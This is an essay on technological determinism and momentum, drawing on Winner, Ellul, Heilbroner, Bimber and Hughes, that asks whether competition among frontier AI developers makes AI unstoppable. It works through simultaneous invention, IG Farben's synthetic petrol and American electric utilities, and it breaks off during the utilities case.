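# Technological momentum and the AI race: does competition drive development regardless of human need?

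## What does it mean to say that technology drives itself?

Technological determinism is the claim that technology develops by its own logic, that it shapes society more than society shapes it, or both. Few writers on technical change accept these claims outright, yet many talk as if they were true. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) described a paradox in which people treat technical development as self-propelling and unstoppable, yet insist in the same discussion that human beings choose each step and are responsible for it. Winner was struck that people show little awareness of the contradiction and even take some pride in holding both views.

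Winner found the habit in the respectable scholarship of the day. The economist Clark Kerr wrote that industrial technique, once loose, "kept spreading and kept advancing", and expected it to sweep away nearly all pre-industrial society by the middle of the twenty-first century. The political scientist David Apter described modernisation as a process within which governments must act, but also held that to be modern is to see life in terms of alternatives and choices. Scholars usually reconcile these ideas by saying that people choose freely within historical limits. Winner thought this an odd kind of freedom if people can only ever choose the next technical step.

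More than forty years later, American senators and their witnesses talked about artificial intelligence (AI) in much the same way. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) studies the Oversight of AI hearings, which the US Senate held in 2023 and 2024 to consider how to regulate AI. William Dally of the chip maker NVIDIA told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal argued that attempts to pause or curb AI were unfeasible. The study concludes that this belief led him to give up on legislation that would slow AI or meaningfully shape it.

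That last step doesn't follow, because someone can think that nobody will stop AI and still think that the law can decide how companies test it or who pays for the damage. Whether the senators and witnesses were confused depends on which of at least four claims about technology they were making.

### Four claims that people run together

One claim is that inventions come in a sequence that people could hardly rearrange, because each depends on earlier ones. The economist Robert Heilbroner's *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) separates this claim from the question of whether the technology of an age determines the form of its society. Inventions can appear without reshaping society, as Winner's book shows with the example of Hero of Alexandria, an inventor of the ancient world. Hero built a primitive steam engine and a primitive wheeled cart on wooden rails, the basic parts of a railway. The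 steam engine remained a toy, and the only use anyone found for the cart was to wheel a god onto the stage during plays.

Someone who believes that technology develops in a fixed order can reply that Hero's world lacked the other things a railway needs, so it was too early for railways. The reply is fair, but it makes the claim harder to test, because any invention that fails to spread can then be called early.

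Another claim is that nobody can stop a technology from arriving and spreading. *Resisting technological inevitability*, a study of Google's Wing delivery drones and resistance to them, distinguishes this idea from determinism in general. Theories of determinism vary in strength, and many leave room for social causes, but inevitability means that people have no influence at all. It is therefore the easiest of the four claims to refute in principle, since one community that keeps the drones out would disprove it. It also has the most obvious use for a company that wants a community to stop objecting.

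A third claim is that technologies reshape society in set ways. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* summarizes this claim as "if x, then y" and gives the example that predicting social media will connect the world is as deterministic as predicting it will destroy democracy. Winner describes the strong version, in which a society's technical base is the fundamental condition of everything else in it and changes in technology are the most important single source of social change. The anthropologist Leslie White held a similar view. He pictured a culture as three layers, with technology at the bottom, social systems in the middle and philosophy on top, and held that technology determines the form of the other two.

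The standard objection to White is that nobody can isolate one cause among so many. Climate, religion, markets and politics all affect a society at once. They also affect its technology, which is why tools for roughly the same job look different in Japan and in Italy. Another objection is that a new device makes an action possible without forcing anyone to take it. Winner granted most of this but continued to pursue the subject. Railways, electrification and mass communications plainly shaped modern life, and saying that there are many causes and that people are free explains very little about how these technologies did so.

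The remaining claim is that technical development serves no human end, or has stopped serving one. This doesn't follow from the claim that nobody can stop technology, though people often infer it. Most of the scholars of modernisation whom Winner read thought it was both irreversible and a great benefit to mankind. And a project that serves nobody may be easy to cancel.

A person can accept one of the four claims about smartphones and reject the rest. A parent might accept that inventions have an order, because she thinks the smartphone had to come after small batteries, cheap radio chips and mobile networks. But she also campaigns to keep phones out of the local school, which makes sense only if people can refuse a technology in at least some places. She doubts that phones make every child anxious, because her two children use them quite differently. And she knows what the phones are for,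 because she bought them so that the children could ring home. Her neighbour disagrees about the order and thinks phones could have turned out very differently. But the bank, the bus company and the school now all expect a family to own one, so the neighbour thinks no family can really opt out.

### Names for the positions

The neighbour's idea that phones could have turned out differently belongs to *social shaping*, the view that choices, interests and institutions decide which technologies people build and what form they take. On this view, a technology could repeatedly develop in more than one way, and companies and governments often choose between the options for reasons other than engineering. Merritt Roe Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, a collection of thirteen essays on determinism, presents this as the general view among historians who have looked closely at where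 technologies come from. They see technologies as social products, which democracies can control.

The other half, that families can no longer opt out, resembles what the historian Thomas Hughes called *technological momentum*, the tendency of a mature technical system to keep growing in the same direction because of the equipment, organisations, skills and interests tied to it. Hughes meant it as a middle position. According to a review of *Does Technology Drive History?*, he thought that social shaping best explains young systems and determinism best explains old ones. The neighbour can therefore be right about both the phone's past and its present.

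The stronger idea of *autonomous technology* is that technical development escapes human direction, so that the people nominally in charge only follow it. Winner took the phrase chiefly from the French thinker Jacques Ellul and used it for every notion that technology is "somehow out of control by human agency". He called the notion "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, and wrote the book to find out why so many intelligent people believed it anyway.

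*Technological determinism* is broader than any of these, and scholars commonly divide it by strength. *Organizing and reframing technological determinism* (Paragas and Lin, 2016) reports a division in which hard determinism holds that technology is a sufficient or necessary condition of social change, while soft determinism holds that it is one key factor that may contribute to change. A soft determinist and a believer in social shaping may disagree only about emphasis, whereas a hard determinist disagrees with both.

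*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios of AI's future, disputes the strong form of technological determinism, in which technology follows an internal logic and dictates social change. It argues that this view does not hold for much of human history, and that forecasters who rely on it expect too few points at which events could go differently. But it credits determinism with one strength, its attention to hard physical limits. For example, an AI system in a robot needs energy regardless of anyone's interests.

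### Bimber's three senses

In an essay for Smith's collection, the political scientist Bruce Bimber classified versions of technological determinism by what they claim does the determining, rather than by how strong the claim is.

The *nomological* sense rests on laws of nature. *Determining technology* (Swer, 2014) quotes Bimber as saying that, given those laws and the state of technology so far, "there is only one future course of social change". This contains two separate claims. The first is that laws, rather than human will, determine history, and the second is that technology plays a necessary part in how they do so.

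In the *normative* sense, a society may come to value efficiency and productivity above its political and ethical goals. Technology then seems to drive itself, because those in authority judge a new machine only by whether it works better than the old one.

The third sense is *unintended consequences*. Technologies have effects that nobody planned, so the people who start a social change don't fully control it. For example, the engineers who put the internet on phones didn't intend to distract students in class.

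Bimber held that only the nomological sense deserves the word "determinism". In the normative sense, the cause is a set of human values, which people can change, at least in principle. Unintended consequences don't qualify either, because an outcome can surprise everybody without anything having fixed it in advance. Bimber then took the long argument over whether Karl Marx was a technological determinist as a test case, and concluded that a theory of history strict enough to count would be implausible. Bimber therefore advised against using the word in debates about the social consequences of technology.

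Swer objects that hardly anyone has ever held the nomological view, so Bimber "gives us an analytic tool that no one can use". Most writers whom others call determinists hold a looser view, that technology shapes and limits what a society can do. "Hardly anyone" may be slightly overstated, since the reviewer of Smith's collection counts Heilbroner's article as an example of the nomological view, and White's three layers are close to it. Still, Swer seems right on the main point. Refuting the strictest version does not refute the looser ones, which are what people mostly believe.

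Competition between developers fits none of the three senses well. A company that hurries because its rival hurries is not obeying a law of nature. Its managers need not rank efficiency above everything else, and they may foresee the consequences clearly. The pressure on them comes from what other people do, though they may find it hard to tell that pressure from an outside force.

### Need, demand and preference

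EBSCO's *Technological determinism* sets out a common-sense objection to the claim that technology serves no human purpose. Society may reorganise itself around a technology, but society's desires and demands drove its development. Companies develop new drugs, for example, because people already have illnesses they want treated.

The objection is partly right, but "desires and demands" covers three things that can differ. *Need* is what people require to live well, *demand* is what someone will pay for, and *preference* is what people say they want. For a drug that treats a common disease in a rich country, the three mostly coincide. A disease of very poor people creates a great deal of need but hardly any demand, so a company that follows demand will not work on it. Someone may pay every month for a game they say they wish they had never installed, in which case demand conflicts with preference.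 People may also say they want a treatment that does them no good, which is preference without need.

So "people wanted it" can be true of a technology in one sense and false in the others. Whether it is true also depends on which people are meant. When an employer buys software to monitor its staff, the demand is the employer's, and the staff's preferences may have played no part in the purchase.

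### Frontier developers and capability

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. At the end of 2026 the leaders are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Meta and several Chinese companies behind them. *Capability* means what an AI system can do, as distinct from how safe, useful or wanted it is. A model that can find flaws in software has that capability whether its user means to repair the flaws or exploit them. The companies compete largely on capability, and their rivalry has revived the old question. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) has a version of it as its title. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), those who fear that AI will destroy humanity, those who want to speed it up and some critics of both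 all take the determinist position, presenting AI's path as predetermined, but they draw opposite conclusions about what governments should do. The rivalry also gives people a reason to think AI unstoppable without believing in a law of history. Any one company could stop, but its managers can say that another would take its place. Winner discussed that argument in 1977, in a passage about research on DNA: "If we don't do it, somebody else will." This may well be true, but it is a prediction about what other people will choose, and those people can say the same about the speaker.

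## Is technology autonomous, as Ellul and others argued?

Jacques Ellul, a law professor at Bordeaux, made the fullest case for autonomous technology in *The Technological Society* (1954), and Winner took it as the starting point for his own questions. Ellul thought that rivals hardly have a choice about developing technology, whereas people who say that a rival will do the work if they refuse still assume that the rival can choose.

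Ellul used the word *technique* for all the methods, in every field of human activity, that people have worked out by reason and that are the most efficient of their time. The term covers machines such as lathes, but also filing systems and propaganda campaigns. In each case someone has replaced habit or flair with a procedure that gives reliable results. Ellul credited Lenin with doing this for politics, arguing that Lenin's method allowed even a mediocre politician to pursue decent policies on average and avoid catastrophe.

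### Why the most efficient method seems to choose itself

Ellul argued that once people have measured two methods and found one more efficient, the choice between them is settled. He called this *automatism* and compared it to choosing between the numbers 3 and 4, since four is greater than three whatever anyone wishes. In his view, someone who appears to choose a method is only recording a result, which a machine could also do.

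The comparison works only if there is a single scale, but one of Ellul's examples has two, quantity and steadiness. Some firms gave up high-production systems to get steadier production, even though output per head might fall. Ellul counted this as one more improvement in method. But somebody had to decide that steadiness mattered more than quantity, because measurement could not settle the question.

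Ellul's better argument was that people who would rather not judge by efficiency face rivals who do. If they keep to traditional or moral means, they are competing with a power "against which there is no efficacious defense". If they adopt technical means they may win, but they give up the freedom to do things differently. For example, a government under attack from enemy propaganda gets nowhere by appealing to culture or religion and has to answer with its own propaganda. The sociologist Robert Merton, in a foreword to the English edition, applied this to political systems, arguing that once dictatorships use centralised control and propaganda, democracies must use some version of them or fall behind.

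This argument requires only a rival and a method that beats the alternatives by a wide margin, not that technique have any power of its own. Where there is no rival or the margin is small, people can choose a less efficient method. Ellul himself reported such cases: capitalists bought up patents for new machines to keep them out of use, and in 1933 buyers acquired and destroyed machines already running at England's largest glass factory. He expected automatism to crush capitalism for this. More than seventy years later it hasn't, and the glass factory looks more like evidence that owners with enough power over a market can hold back a better machine.

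### How one technique leads to another

Efficiency might explain why people adopt a method that already exists. Ellul explained the supply of new methods by what he called *self-augmentation*, which he stated as two laws: within a given civilisation, technical progress is irreversible, and it tends to grow geometrically rather than arithmetically.

The second law rests on the fact that inventors can combine existing techniques, so more techniques make more combinations possible. Going from ten techniques to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190. Most pairs are useless, so the count doesn't give an actual rate of growth, but it does suggest why progress might speed up without anyone trying harder. Techniques also create problems that require further techniques. Ellul's example was the kitchen waste-disposal unit. Households wash their scraps into the rivers, the bacteria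 that break the scraps down use a lot of oxygen, and engineers must then find a way to oxygenate the rivers.

Every step of that chain involves a person. Householders could have kept using a bin, and a city could have banned the units. Ellul himself wrote that technique advances through the common effort of thousands of technicians, and that all modern people lean towards technical progress because they are so sure of its superiority. So the growth is automatic in that nobody plans it as a whole, but it depends on a conviction that people could lose.

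Ellul's law of irreversibility is hard to test. He accepted that people sometimes abandon a technique because of its bad effects, but held that they do so only as a result of some new technical advance. If abandoning a technique also counts as technical progress, it is unclear what would count as a reversal.

### Why Ellul thought rulers do not steer

Ellul's most detailed example was the French police. By 1951 they had a punched-card index that let detectives start a search from any element of a crime, such as the hour or the weapon. They also kept files on whether they had ever suspected a person of anything, even if no legal case followed. Ellul guessed that this could affect half the adult men in France. He thought this surveillance had grown without any wicked plan. To be sure of catching criminals, he argued, the police must know about everyone, and citizens who dislike the police still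 approve each improvement because they want order.

His other main case, the atomic bomb, is weaker. Ellul noted that researchers in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France had reached almost the same point by 1939. He conceded that governments decided how fast the work went and that war turned it towards a weapon. But he maintained that anyone who wanted atomic power had to develop the bomb first, because industrial use posed all the same problems and more. The history doesn't support this. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before anyone tested a bomb, and a power station doesn't need a mechanism for setting off an explosion. The American government chose to pay for the bomb first largely because it feared that Germany would build one, and this rivalry made the choice very hard to avoid.

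Ellul attached a condition to his forecast. Winner quotes Ellul's warning to American readers that events would go as he described "if man does not pull himself together and assert himself". The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* calls it unjust and superficial to describe him as a doomsayer. The condition means he was not a fatalist, but it also weakens the claim that technology is autonomous. If people could stop the process by asserting themselves, then they have given up control that they could still take back.

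### Is there a fixed sequence of inventions?

Heilbroner defended the narrower claim that societies which develop a technology of production go down "one and only one grand avenue of advance", from the hand-mill to the steam-mill, then to hydroelectric and nuclear power. He gave three reasons for this.

- **Simultaneous invention.** Different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that they are working along a common frontier of knowledge.
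- **No leaps ahead.** Most advances look like small steps from what came before. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700.
- **Predictability.** Many scientists, he ventured, would be willing to make general predictions of technical capability twenty-five or even fifty years ahead.

The last of these is the weakest, because willingness to make predictions does not show that they are right. Heilbroner himself cites a catalogue of "chastening mistakes" in a footnote. Ellul, who might seem likely to agree with him, thought that nobody could know even a short time ahead where the next invention would appear. The absence of leaps is more convincing, although any course of development looks more gradual in hindsight than it was. The economist Arthur Diamond (2026) disagrees in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, criticising the theory of the "adjacent possible",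 which holds that new inventions lie one step away from existing ones.

Heilbroner also gave a reason why technologies should appear in a certain order. Builders need knowledge, and they need other industries that can make the parts. James Watt and Matthew Boulton understood steam well enough, but had great trouble getting a piston to fit its cylinder. Charles Babbage designed a calculating machine that the workshops of his day couldn't support. This reasoning seems right, but it explains only why some technologies can't come early, not why they must come at all or take one form. Heilbroner admitted that social conditions affect where a technology takes hold. Interchangeable parts appeared in France and then in England, but failed to take hold in either country. They succeeded in America, where the government supported them and labour was expensive.

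One of his footnotes counts against the idea of a single avenue of technological development. To show that inventions arrive in clusters, he quotes a count of 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. The clustering may well show that inventors draw on shared knowledge, but if there are 21 ways to fly, a society that wants to fly can choose among them.

### What lists of simultaneous inventions can prove

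The classic evidence for simultaneous invention comes from *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, in which the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both came up with the telephone in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, though nobody can know them in advance. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes one of their questions, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" and adds that, if such convergence is real, a second run of history should produce much the same inventions in much the same order.

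The answer to that question depends heavily on the condition introduced by "given". The list is also looser than its reputation suggests. Most of its entries come from science and mathematics rather than industry, and some of the dates are far apart. Gregor Mendel's results on heredity date from 1865 and their rediscovery from 1900. A geometrical doctrine of Nikolai Lobachevsky's from 1840 appears beside Giovanni Saccheri's version from 1733. A gap of a century may mean that someone else would eventually have made the discovery, but it hardly suggests that conditions at the time made it likely.

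A bigger problem is that the list leaves out ideas that only one person had. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists therefore prove only that several people can have the same idea. Better data come from structural biology, where researchers deposit their models of proteins confidentially before they publish. This let Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein see when separate teams had been working on the same protein, which they found for 2.9 percent of proteins. The rate for American patents was far lower, at about 0.02 percent.

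Clancy then asks what happens if a researcher drops an idea. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is between 54 and 67 percent (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). But ideas that look important attract more people, and if the yearly chance is 10 percent, the chance that nobody has published the idea falls to 12 percent. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of knowledge is robust but the positions of the branches and twigs are not.

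In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter looked for independent efforts at about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. He found some kind of multiple effort for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72, or 38 percent. The larger count includes people who only described a workable mechanism, such as Julius Lilienfeld, who patented an idea for a transistor in 1926 that almost certainly nobody could have built at the time. The smaller count is a useful check on the legal scholar Mark Lemley's claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that separate teams invent almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time.

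War and secrecy have sometimes separated scientists for long enough to roughly approximate running history twice. Clancy describes a comparison of the titles of scientific papers before and after 1914, when the First World War cut scientists on the two sides off from each other. Their topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for twenty years, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. This evidence is about research, so it bears only indirectly on engines and factories. But engineers also have room to differ. *Technological inevitability* (2008) uses the example of *Networks of Power*, Thomas Hughes's history of electrification, and reports that the same discoveries in electricity could have led to several different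 machines. In another essay, Clancy argues that early accidents change what comes later, but he rejects the view that any small change would send technology down a radically different path.

Merton collected 261 multiple discoveries. His *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* calls discoveries virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Social needs can attract that attention. For example, lamps were causing fires in mines, so many inventors worked on a safety lamp. The AI company Mechanize has used simultaneous discovery to argue for determinism about AI, but the evidence is just as compatible with societies deciding which problems their inventors work on.

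### Winner's reworking: drift, imperative and reverse adaptation

Winner wanted to keep what Ellul got right without accepting that technology is an irresistible force. He asked at which points technology develops without human will guiding the result, and whether people's attachment to technical change has eroded their ability to choose anything else.

*Technological drift* occurs when people adopt many technologies whose effects they neither foresee nor intend, and their society ends up in a state nobody chose. Ellul described how growers in Brazil cleared forest to plant sugar cane, considering only the immediate yield. The rivers became torrents and carried off the topsoil, until farming was impossible. No law of history was at work, and the growers acted freely, but they did not choose the erosion that followed.

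The *technological imperative* is the chain of other things that a device needs before it will work. An office that installed a punched-card machine for its accounts also had to reorganise how clerks entered, grouped, totalled and compared the figures. It needed trained operators and a steady supply of cards. All this is necessary only if the office wants to keep the machine. But each addition makes the machine harder to give up, and people who never wanted it may find that their jobs now depend on it.

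*Reverse adaptation* is the adjustment of human ends to fit the available means. Winner writes, in a passage from his book reprinted by Mars Hill Audio, that efficiency, speed and precise measurement become ends in themselves, even in areas of life where people would once have thought them inappropriate. Suppose a school buys a machine for marking multiple-choice tests, to save its teachers time. The teachers start to teach what the tests can measure, parents compare the scores, and after some years people equate a good education with a high score.

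If this happens often, people's satisfaction with a technology, the usual evidence that it serves them, becomes less reliable. The parents are satisfied with the scores, but only because their idea of education has changed to suit the machine. But new technologies have always given people new goals, and some of these are worth having. Before telephones, few people wanted to talk to a relative overseas every week. To call an adaptation "reverse", a critic needs a standard of what people require that doesn't itself come from the technology, and such standards are hard to agree on.

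### Who or what is acting?

The American historian Henry Adams looked for a law of nature behind technical growth. The huge dynamos at the Paris exposition of 1900 moved him in a way he compared to the first Christians' feeling for the Cross. He later proposed a *law of acceleration*, by which civilisation's control over physical force doubles repeatedly. His evidence was that world coal output had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, and that a ton yielded three or four times as much power at the end of the period as at the start. Six doublings make a factor of 64, so on his figures people were getting about 200 to 250 times as much power from coal in 1900 as in 1840.

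Adams thought no such law would relax to suit human convenience. Winner objects that Adams explained the growth at the wrong level and should have cited America's rising population, new industrial cities and shrinking western frontier. Any of these trends could slow down, and the curve that summarizes them cannot keep them going unless people act on it because they believe in it, as the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued they do. The same objection applies to Ellul's law of geometric growth.

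Critics also accuse Ellul of *reification*, or treating an abstraction as a thing, and of giving that thing a mind. He did write that technique "pursues its own course" and "tolerates no judgment from without". Winner partly defends him, arguing that social scientists reify "society", "family" and "bureaucracy" all the time and could hardly write otherwise. Winner adds that the talk of a mind expresses Ellul's thesis, which is that people have invested so much of their lives in methods and machines that they have come to resemble them, and that neither can now do without the other.

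That excuses Ellul's vocabulary more than his explanations. A historian who writes that a bureaucracy refused a request could also say which officials refused it and why. Ellul often treats those details as irrelevant because he has already decided that the officials' intentions make no difference. Winner makes a similar complaint about writers who describe machines as evolving like species. Their categories leave out free human agents from the start, so they conclude that human beings play almost no part.

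A century earlier, Karl Marx too had described machinery as an alien force that dwarfs the worker, but he insisted that it had a "master", the capitalist who owned it. He reasoned that what workers make can confront them as an alien power only if it belongs to someone else. On this view, technology is not autonomous, because a small class controls it.

Winner reads Ellul as arguing that technology no longer needs anyone to direct it, and that an elite's privileges prove only that it has "a comfortable seat for the ride". One test is to compare societies with different people in charge. The Soviet Union abolished the capitalist, yet Heilbroner observed that its technical base resembled that of old-fashioned capitalism. He thought Marx would have been closer to the truth had he written that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial manager, instead of the industrial capitalist. Ellul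 noted that new machines displaced workers under both systems. Capitalist countries left them to wait for new jobs, while the Soviet Union retrained them or sent them to another part of the country, and he found both solutions inhumane.

This suggests that ownership matters less than Marx thought, but it doesn't show that nobody controls technology. Soviet planners, like capitalists, wanted to maximise production and might have built similar factories for that reason. A worker might also care a good deal whether he was unemployed or retrained.

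Heilbroner traced technology's apparent autonomy to the market economy, in which many separate firms adopt machines because it is profitable and nobody decides on the total. Governments that believe in leaving markets alone do little to soften the effects. To the people affected, technical change then looks like an impersonal force from outside, although it consists entirely of decisions. Heilbroner therefore thought technological determinism was a problem of a particular period, when societies had released the forces of technical change but had only rudimentary agencies for controlling them.

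The cultural historian Leo Marx blamed part of the confusion on the word "technology". "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen," he wrote in a 2010 essay quoted in Nathan Schneider's *Technology as “an all-purpose agent of change”*. Leo Marx thought that people had nonetheless given the concept a magical power to act, which relieves citizens of difficult decisions and makes them feel politically powerless. Winner found that Webster's dictionary had broadened its definition from "industrial science" in 1909 to, by 1961, the totality of means that a people uses to provide itself with material goods. People can easily believe that something so broad is out of control, and would struggle to say who might be controlling it.

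Schneider tells his students to avoid the word and name the particular thing they mean. This makes it easier to check whether anyone is in charge, though it doesn't prove that anyone is. Ellul, for example, claimed that police technique leads by necessity to the surveillance of everyone. In more specific terms, the French police kept files on people they had once suspected, and Baylot, the Prefect of Police, told the press about it in 1951. If Ellul was right about most citizens, they wanted order enough to let him.

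## How does a technological system gain momentum, and has AI gained it?

The historian Thomas Hughes explained technical change by naming the people who brought it about. He studied large *technological systems*, by which he meant machines together with the companies, banks, laws and schools that keep them running. An electricity system, for example, includes turbines and cables, as well as the commission that approves prices and the university department that trains engineers.

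Hughes called the people who assemble such systems *system builders*. His examples in *The System Must Be First*, a chapter of his book *American Genesis*, include Henry Ford, whose car business took in mines, railways and blast furnaces, and Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electricity supply. Insull liked to show charts comparing Chicago with London. The London companies sold few units of electricity at a high price and a large profit on each, while Insull kept cutting prices to sell more. Hughes thought some system builders wanted money or power, but they all shared a drive to order, centralise, control and expand, whether or not society gained from it.

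### Where inventors find their problems

The parts of a growing system improve at different rates. Hughes called a part that falls behind and holds back the rest a *reverse salient*. For example, the filaments in Edison's lighting system burned out too soon, and until someone fixed them, the generators and wiring were of little use. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an American Heritage interview, Hughes explains that he took the phrase from a college lecture on the battle of Verdun, where a bulge in the front line had forced the French to concentrate their efforts.

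Improving one part of a system can also cause trouble in another. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, gives the example of the ship's compass. In the nineteenth century shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones, and later added electric motors and lights. The iron and the motors disturbed the magnetic compass. Naval guns were also gaining range, so a small compass error could now cause a large miss. By the eve of the First World War, Elmer Sperry and several other inventors had introduced the gyrocompass, which relies on the earth's rotation instead of magnetism. An arms race helped fund the work. Ellul told a similar story about the kitchen waste-disposal unit, but Hughes's is more informative because it includes who worked on the problem and why anyone paid them.

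An invention is *conservative*, in Hughes's terms, if it improves an existing system and *radical* if it starts a new one. The same problem can lead to either. Edison's direct-current system could not send power far at a reasonable cost. His company tried better wiring and storage batteries, but other engineers turned to alternating current, and their system displaced his. In *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*, Shields (2007) points out that, contrary to Hughes's suggestion, correcting a reverse salient doesn't always add to a system's momentum, because a radical solution may ruin the system that had the problem.

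Large companies mostly want conservative inventions, because a radical one could make their factories and their employees' skills worthless. Hughes knew an inventor whose employer encouraged him to leave and paid for him to set up his own workshop, to get him away from the corporate bureaucracy.

### Why young systems are easier to change

Few people stand to lose much when a young system changes. Its builders haven't settled on standards, its lenders haven't lent much, and outsiders such as town councils can still tell the builders what to do. As the system grows, the builders try to bring these outside influences under their control. They buy up suppliers, hire graduates from courses designed for the industry and learn to work with regulators. Meanwhile, customers arrange their homes and businesses around the service. Hughes therefore thought that society shapes a system while it is young,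 but that the system has more influence on society once it matures.

London's electricity supply shows how much power outsiders can have in a technological system's early years. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single system with a few large power stations. Hughes reports that Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and 49 types of supply system, running at 10 different frequencies. A Londoner might use different kinds of electricity at home, at work and in the street.

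The cause was a series of laws, beginning in 1882, that largely kept electricity supply within the boundaries of parishes, counties and other local authorities. Local governments could not regulate or buy a company that spread beyond their borders, and the British valued their local governments highly. The Institution of Electrical Engineers complained about "arbitrary boundaries, mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin". British engineers were not to blame, since they designed their stations well and could buy American and German equipment.

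The law and local authorities delayed large electrical systems in London, and so determined for several decades what form electricity took there. American Heritage's introduction says that small-town councils stopped electrification cold for many years, but that is too strong for London, where people had electricity, though it was expensive. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, a summary of his *Networks of Power*, the patchwork of small systems impeded London's industrial development while Chicago's output rose rapidly. Parliament did not legislate for a national grid until 1926.

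### Synthetic petrol in Germany

Hughes introduced the idea of technological momentum in 1969 to help explain why the German chemical company IG Farben worked with the Nazis. As Shields recounts, chemists at BASF, which later became part of IG Farben, used the Haber-Bosch process to make ammonia at very high pressures during the First World War. After the war they wanted new problems to use their skills and equipment on, so they took up *hydrogenation*, which makes petrol by combining coal with hydrogen. In 1926 the company built a plant for this at Leuna. The plant was making 70,000 tons of petrol a year by late 1929, which disappointed the executives, and 100,000 by 1931.

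Then the Depression ruined the market. Closing Leuna would have meant giving up a large investment, and the technical men who had become managers regarded hydrogenation as their own. In December 1933 IG Farben signed a contract to supply the new government with synthetic petrol. Prosecutors at Nuremberg later used the contract as a basis for a conspiracy charge, which the tribunal did not uphold. Hughes wanted historians to consider another motive, the company's determination to keep the plant running, though he did not try to refute the charge.

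Germany's need for fuel explains part of this more simply. The country had plenty of coal but no oil of its own, and its military planners knew that another war would take vast quantities of fuel. *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry* (Stranges, 1984) describes scientists and engineers who wanted to ensure that Germany would never be without petroleum. So the government had reasons to want synthetic petrol whatever happened to Leuna. Momentum explains only why the company was so willing to sell it. That willingness had large consequences if the Science History Institute's *Not Counting Chemistry* is right that the coal hydrogenation works kept Germany fighting in the Second World War.

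### How momentum differs from autonomy

Hughes's early language made momentum sound like autonomous technology. He called it "a compelling dynamic force" and wrote that the technology "hung heavily upon the corporation". The historian Eugene Ferguson took him to mean that a system has its own logic, which pushes the technologists along. Hughes later moved away from this imagery, writing in 1987 that systems "do not become autonomous; they acquire momentum".

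The two ideas differ over what would happen if people changed their minds. What IG Farben's directors wanted would hardly matter if technology were autonomous in Ellul's sense, but it matters a great deal in Hughes's account, because momentum consists partly of what people want. The directors wanted to save their plant, and the chemists wanted to use what they knew. The directors could have written off Leuna, though at great expense. Hughes noted that car makers, who had as much momentum as anyone, still had to respond when the public and the government demanded better mileage and less pollution. But he thought that turning a mature system usually took a large shock, or "a confluence of contingency, catastrophe and conversion".

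### How American electric power gained momentum

American electric utilities gained momentum for about seventy years and then lost much of it. Hirsh and Sovacool's *Technological Systems and Momentum Change* begins with Edison's power station of 1882, which turned 2.5 percent of the energy in its fuel into electricity. By the 1960s the best plants reached about 40 percent, and the average plant about 33 percent. The machines also grew much larger. The first three machines in this table belonged to Insull's company and the last two to other utilities.

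| Year | Capacity of a large new generating unit |
|---|---|
| 1905 | 5 megawatts |
| 1911 | 12 megawatts |
| 1929 | 208 megawatts |
| 1965 | 1,000 megawatts |
| 1972 | 1,300 megawatts |

Larger equipment saved money partly because of geometry. A pipe with three times the circumference carries nine times as much steam, but needs only about three times as much metal if its walls stay the same thickness. One large turbine also needs fewer staff and less surrounding equipment than two small ones.

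In 2004 money, households paid 544 cents for a kilowatt-hour in 1892 and 10 cents in 1970. Low prices encouraged people to buy appliances and use more electricity, and the extra demand justified still larger turbines. Consumption grew by 12 percent a year from 1900 to 1920, doubling about every six years, and by about 7 percent a year from 1920 to 1973, doubling about every ten.

The government also became one of the utilities' most useful supporters. When Insull took over his company in 1892, Chicago had 20 competing suppliers. By 1907 he had consolidated them into a virtual monopoly. He had argued since 1898 that the state should regulate companies like his, because regulation would make a monopoly look legitimate and protect it from a takeover by the city. It would also let the company borrow more cheaply, since regulators practically guaranteed its income. State commissions had few resources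 to counter the companies' well-paid lawyers and consultants. Hirsh and Sovacool conclude that the managers captured the regulators, who enjoyed the prestige of their connection to an industry whose prices kept falling.

Bankers made money by financing the power stations, and manufacturers such as General Electric and Westinghouse made money by equipping them. Universities, starting with MIT and Cornell, created degree courses in electrical engineering, so thousands of people built careers that depended on the industry. Customers had cheap electricity and little reason to complain. All of these people benefited from the growth, so they didn't need to believe that technology was unstoppable to support it.

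### What turned the utilities

The first problems were in engineering. In the 1960s the most efficient plants proved unreliable, and managers stopped ordering them. Then units of more than 1,000 megawatts developed distorted turbine blades and furnace problems, so managers went back to smaller ones. In Hughes's terms, these problems were reverse salients that nobody managed to correct.

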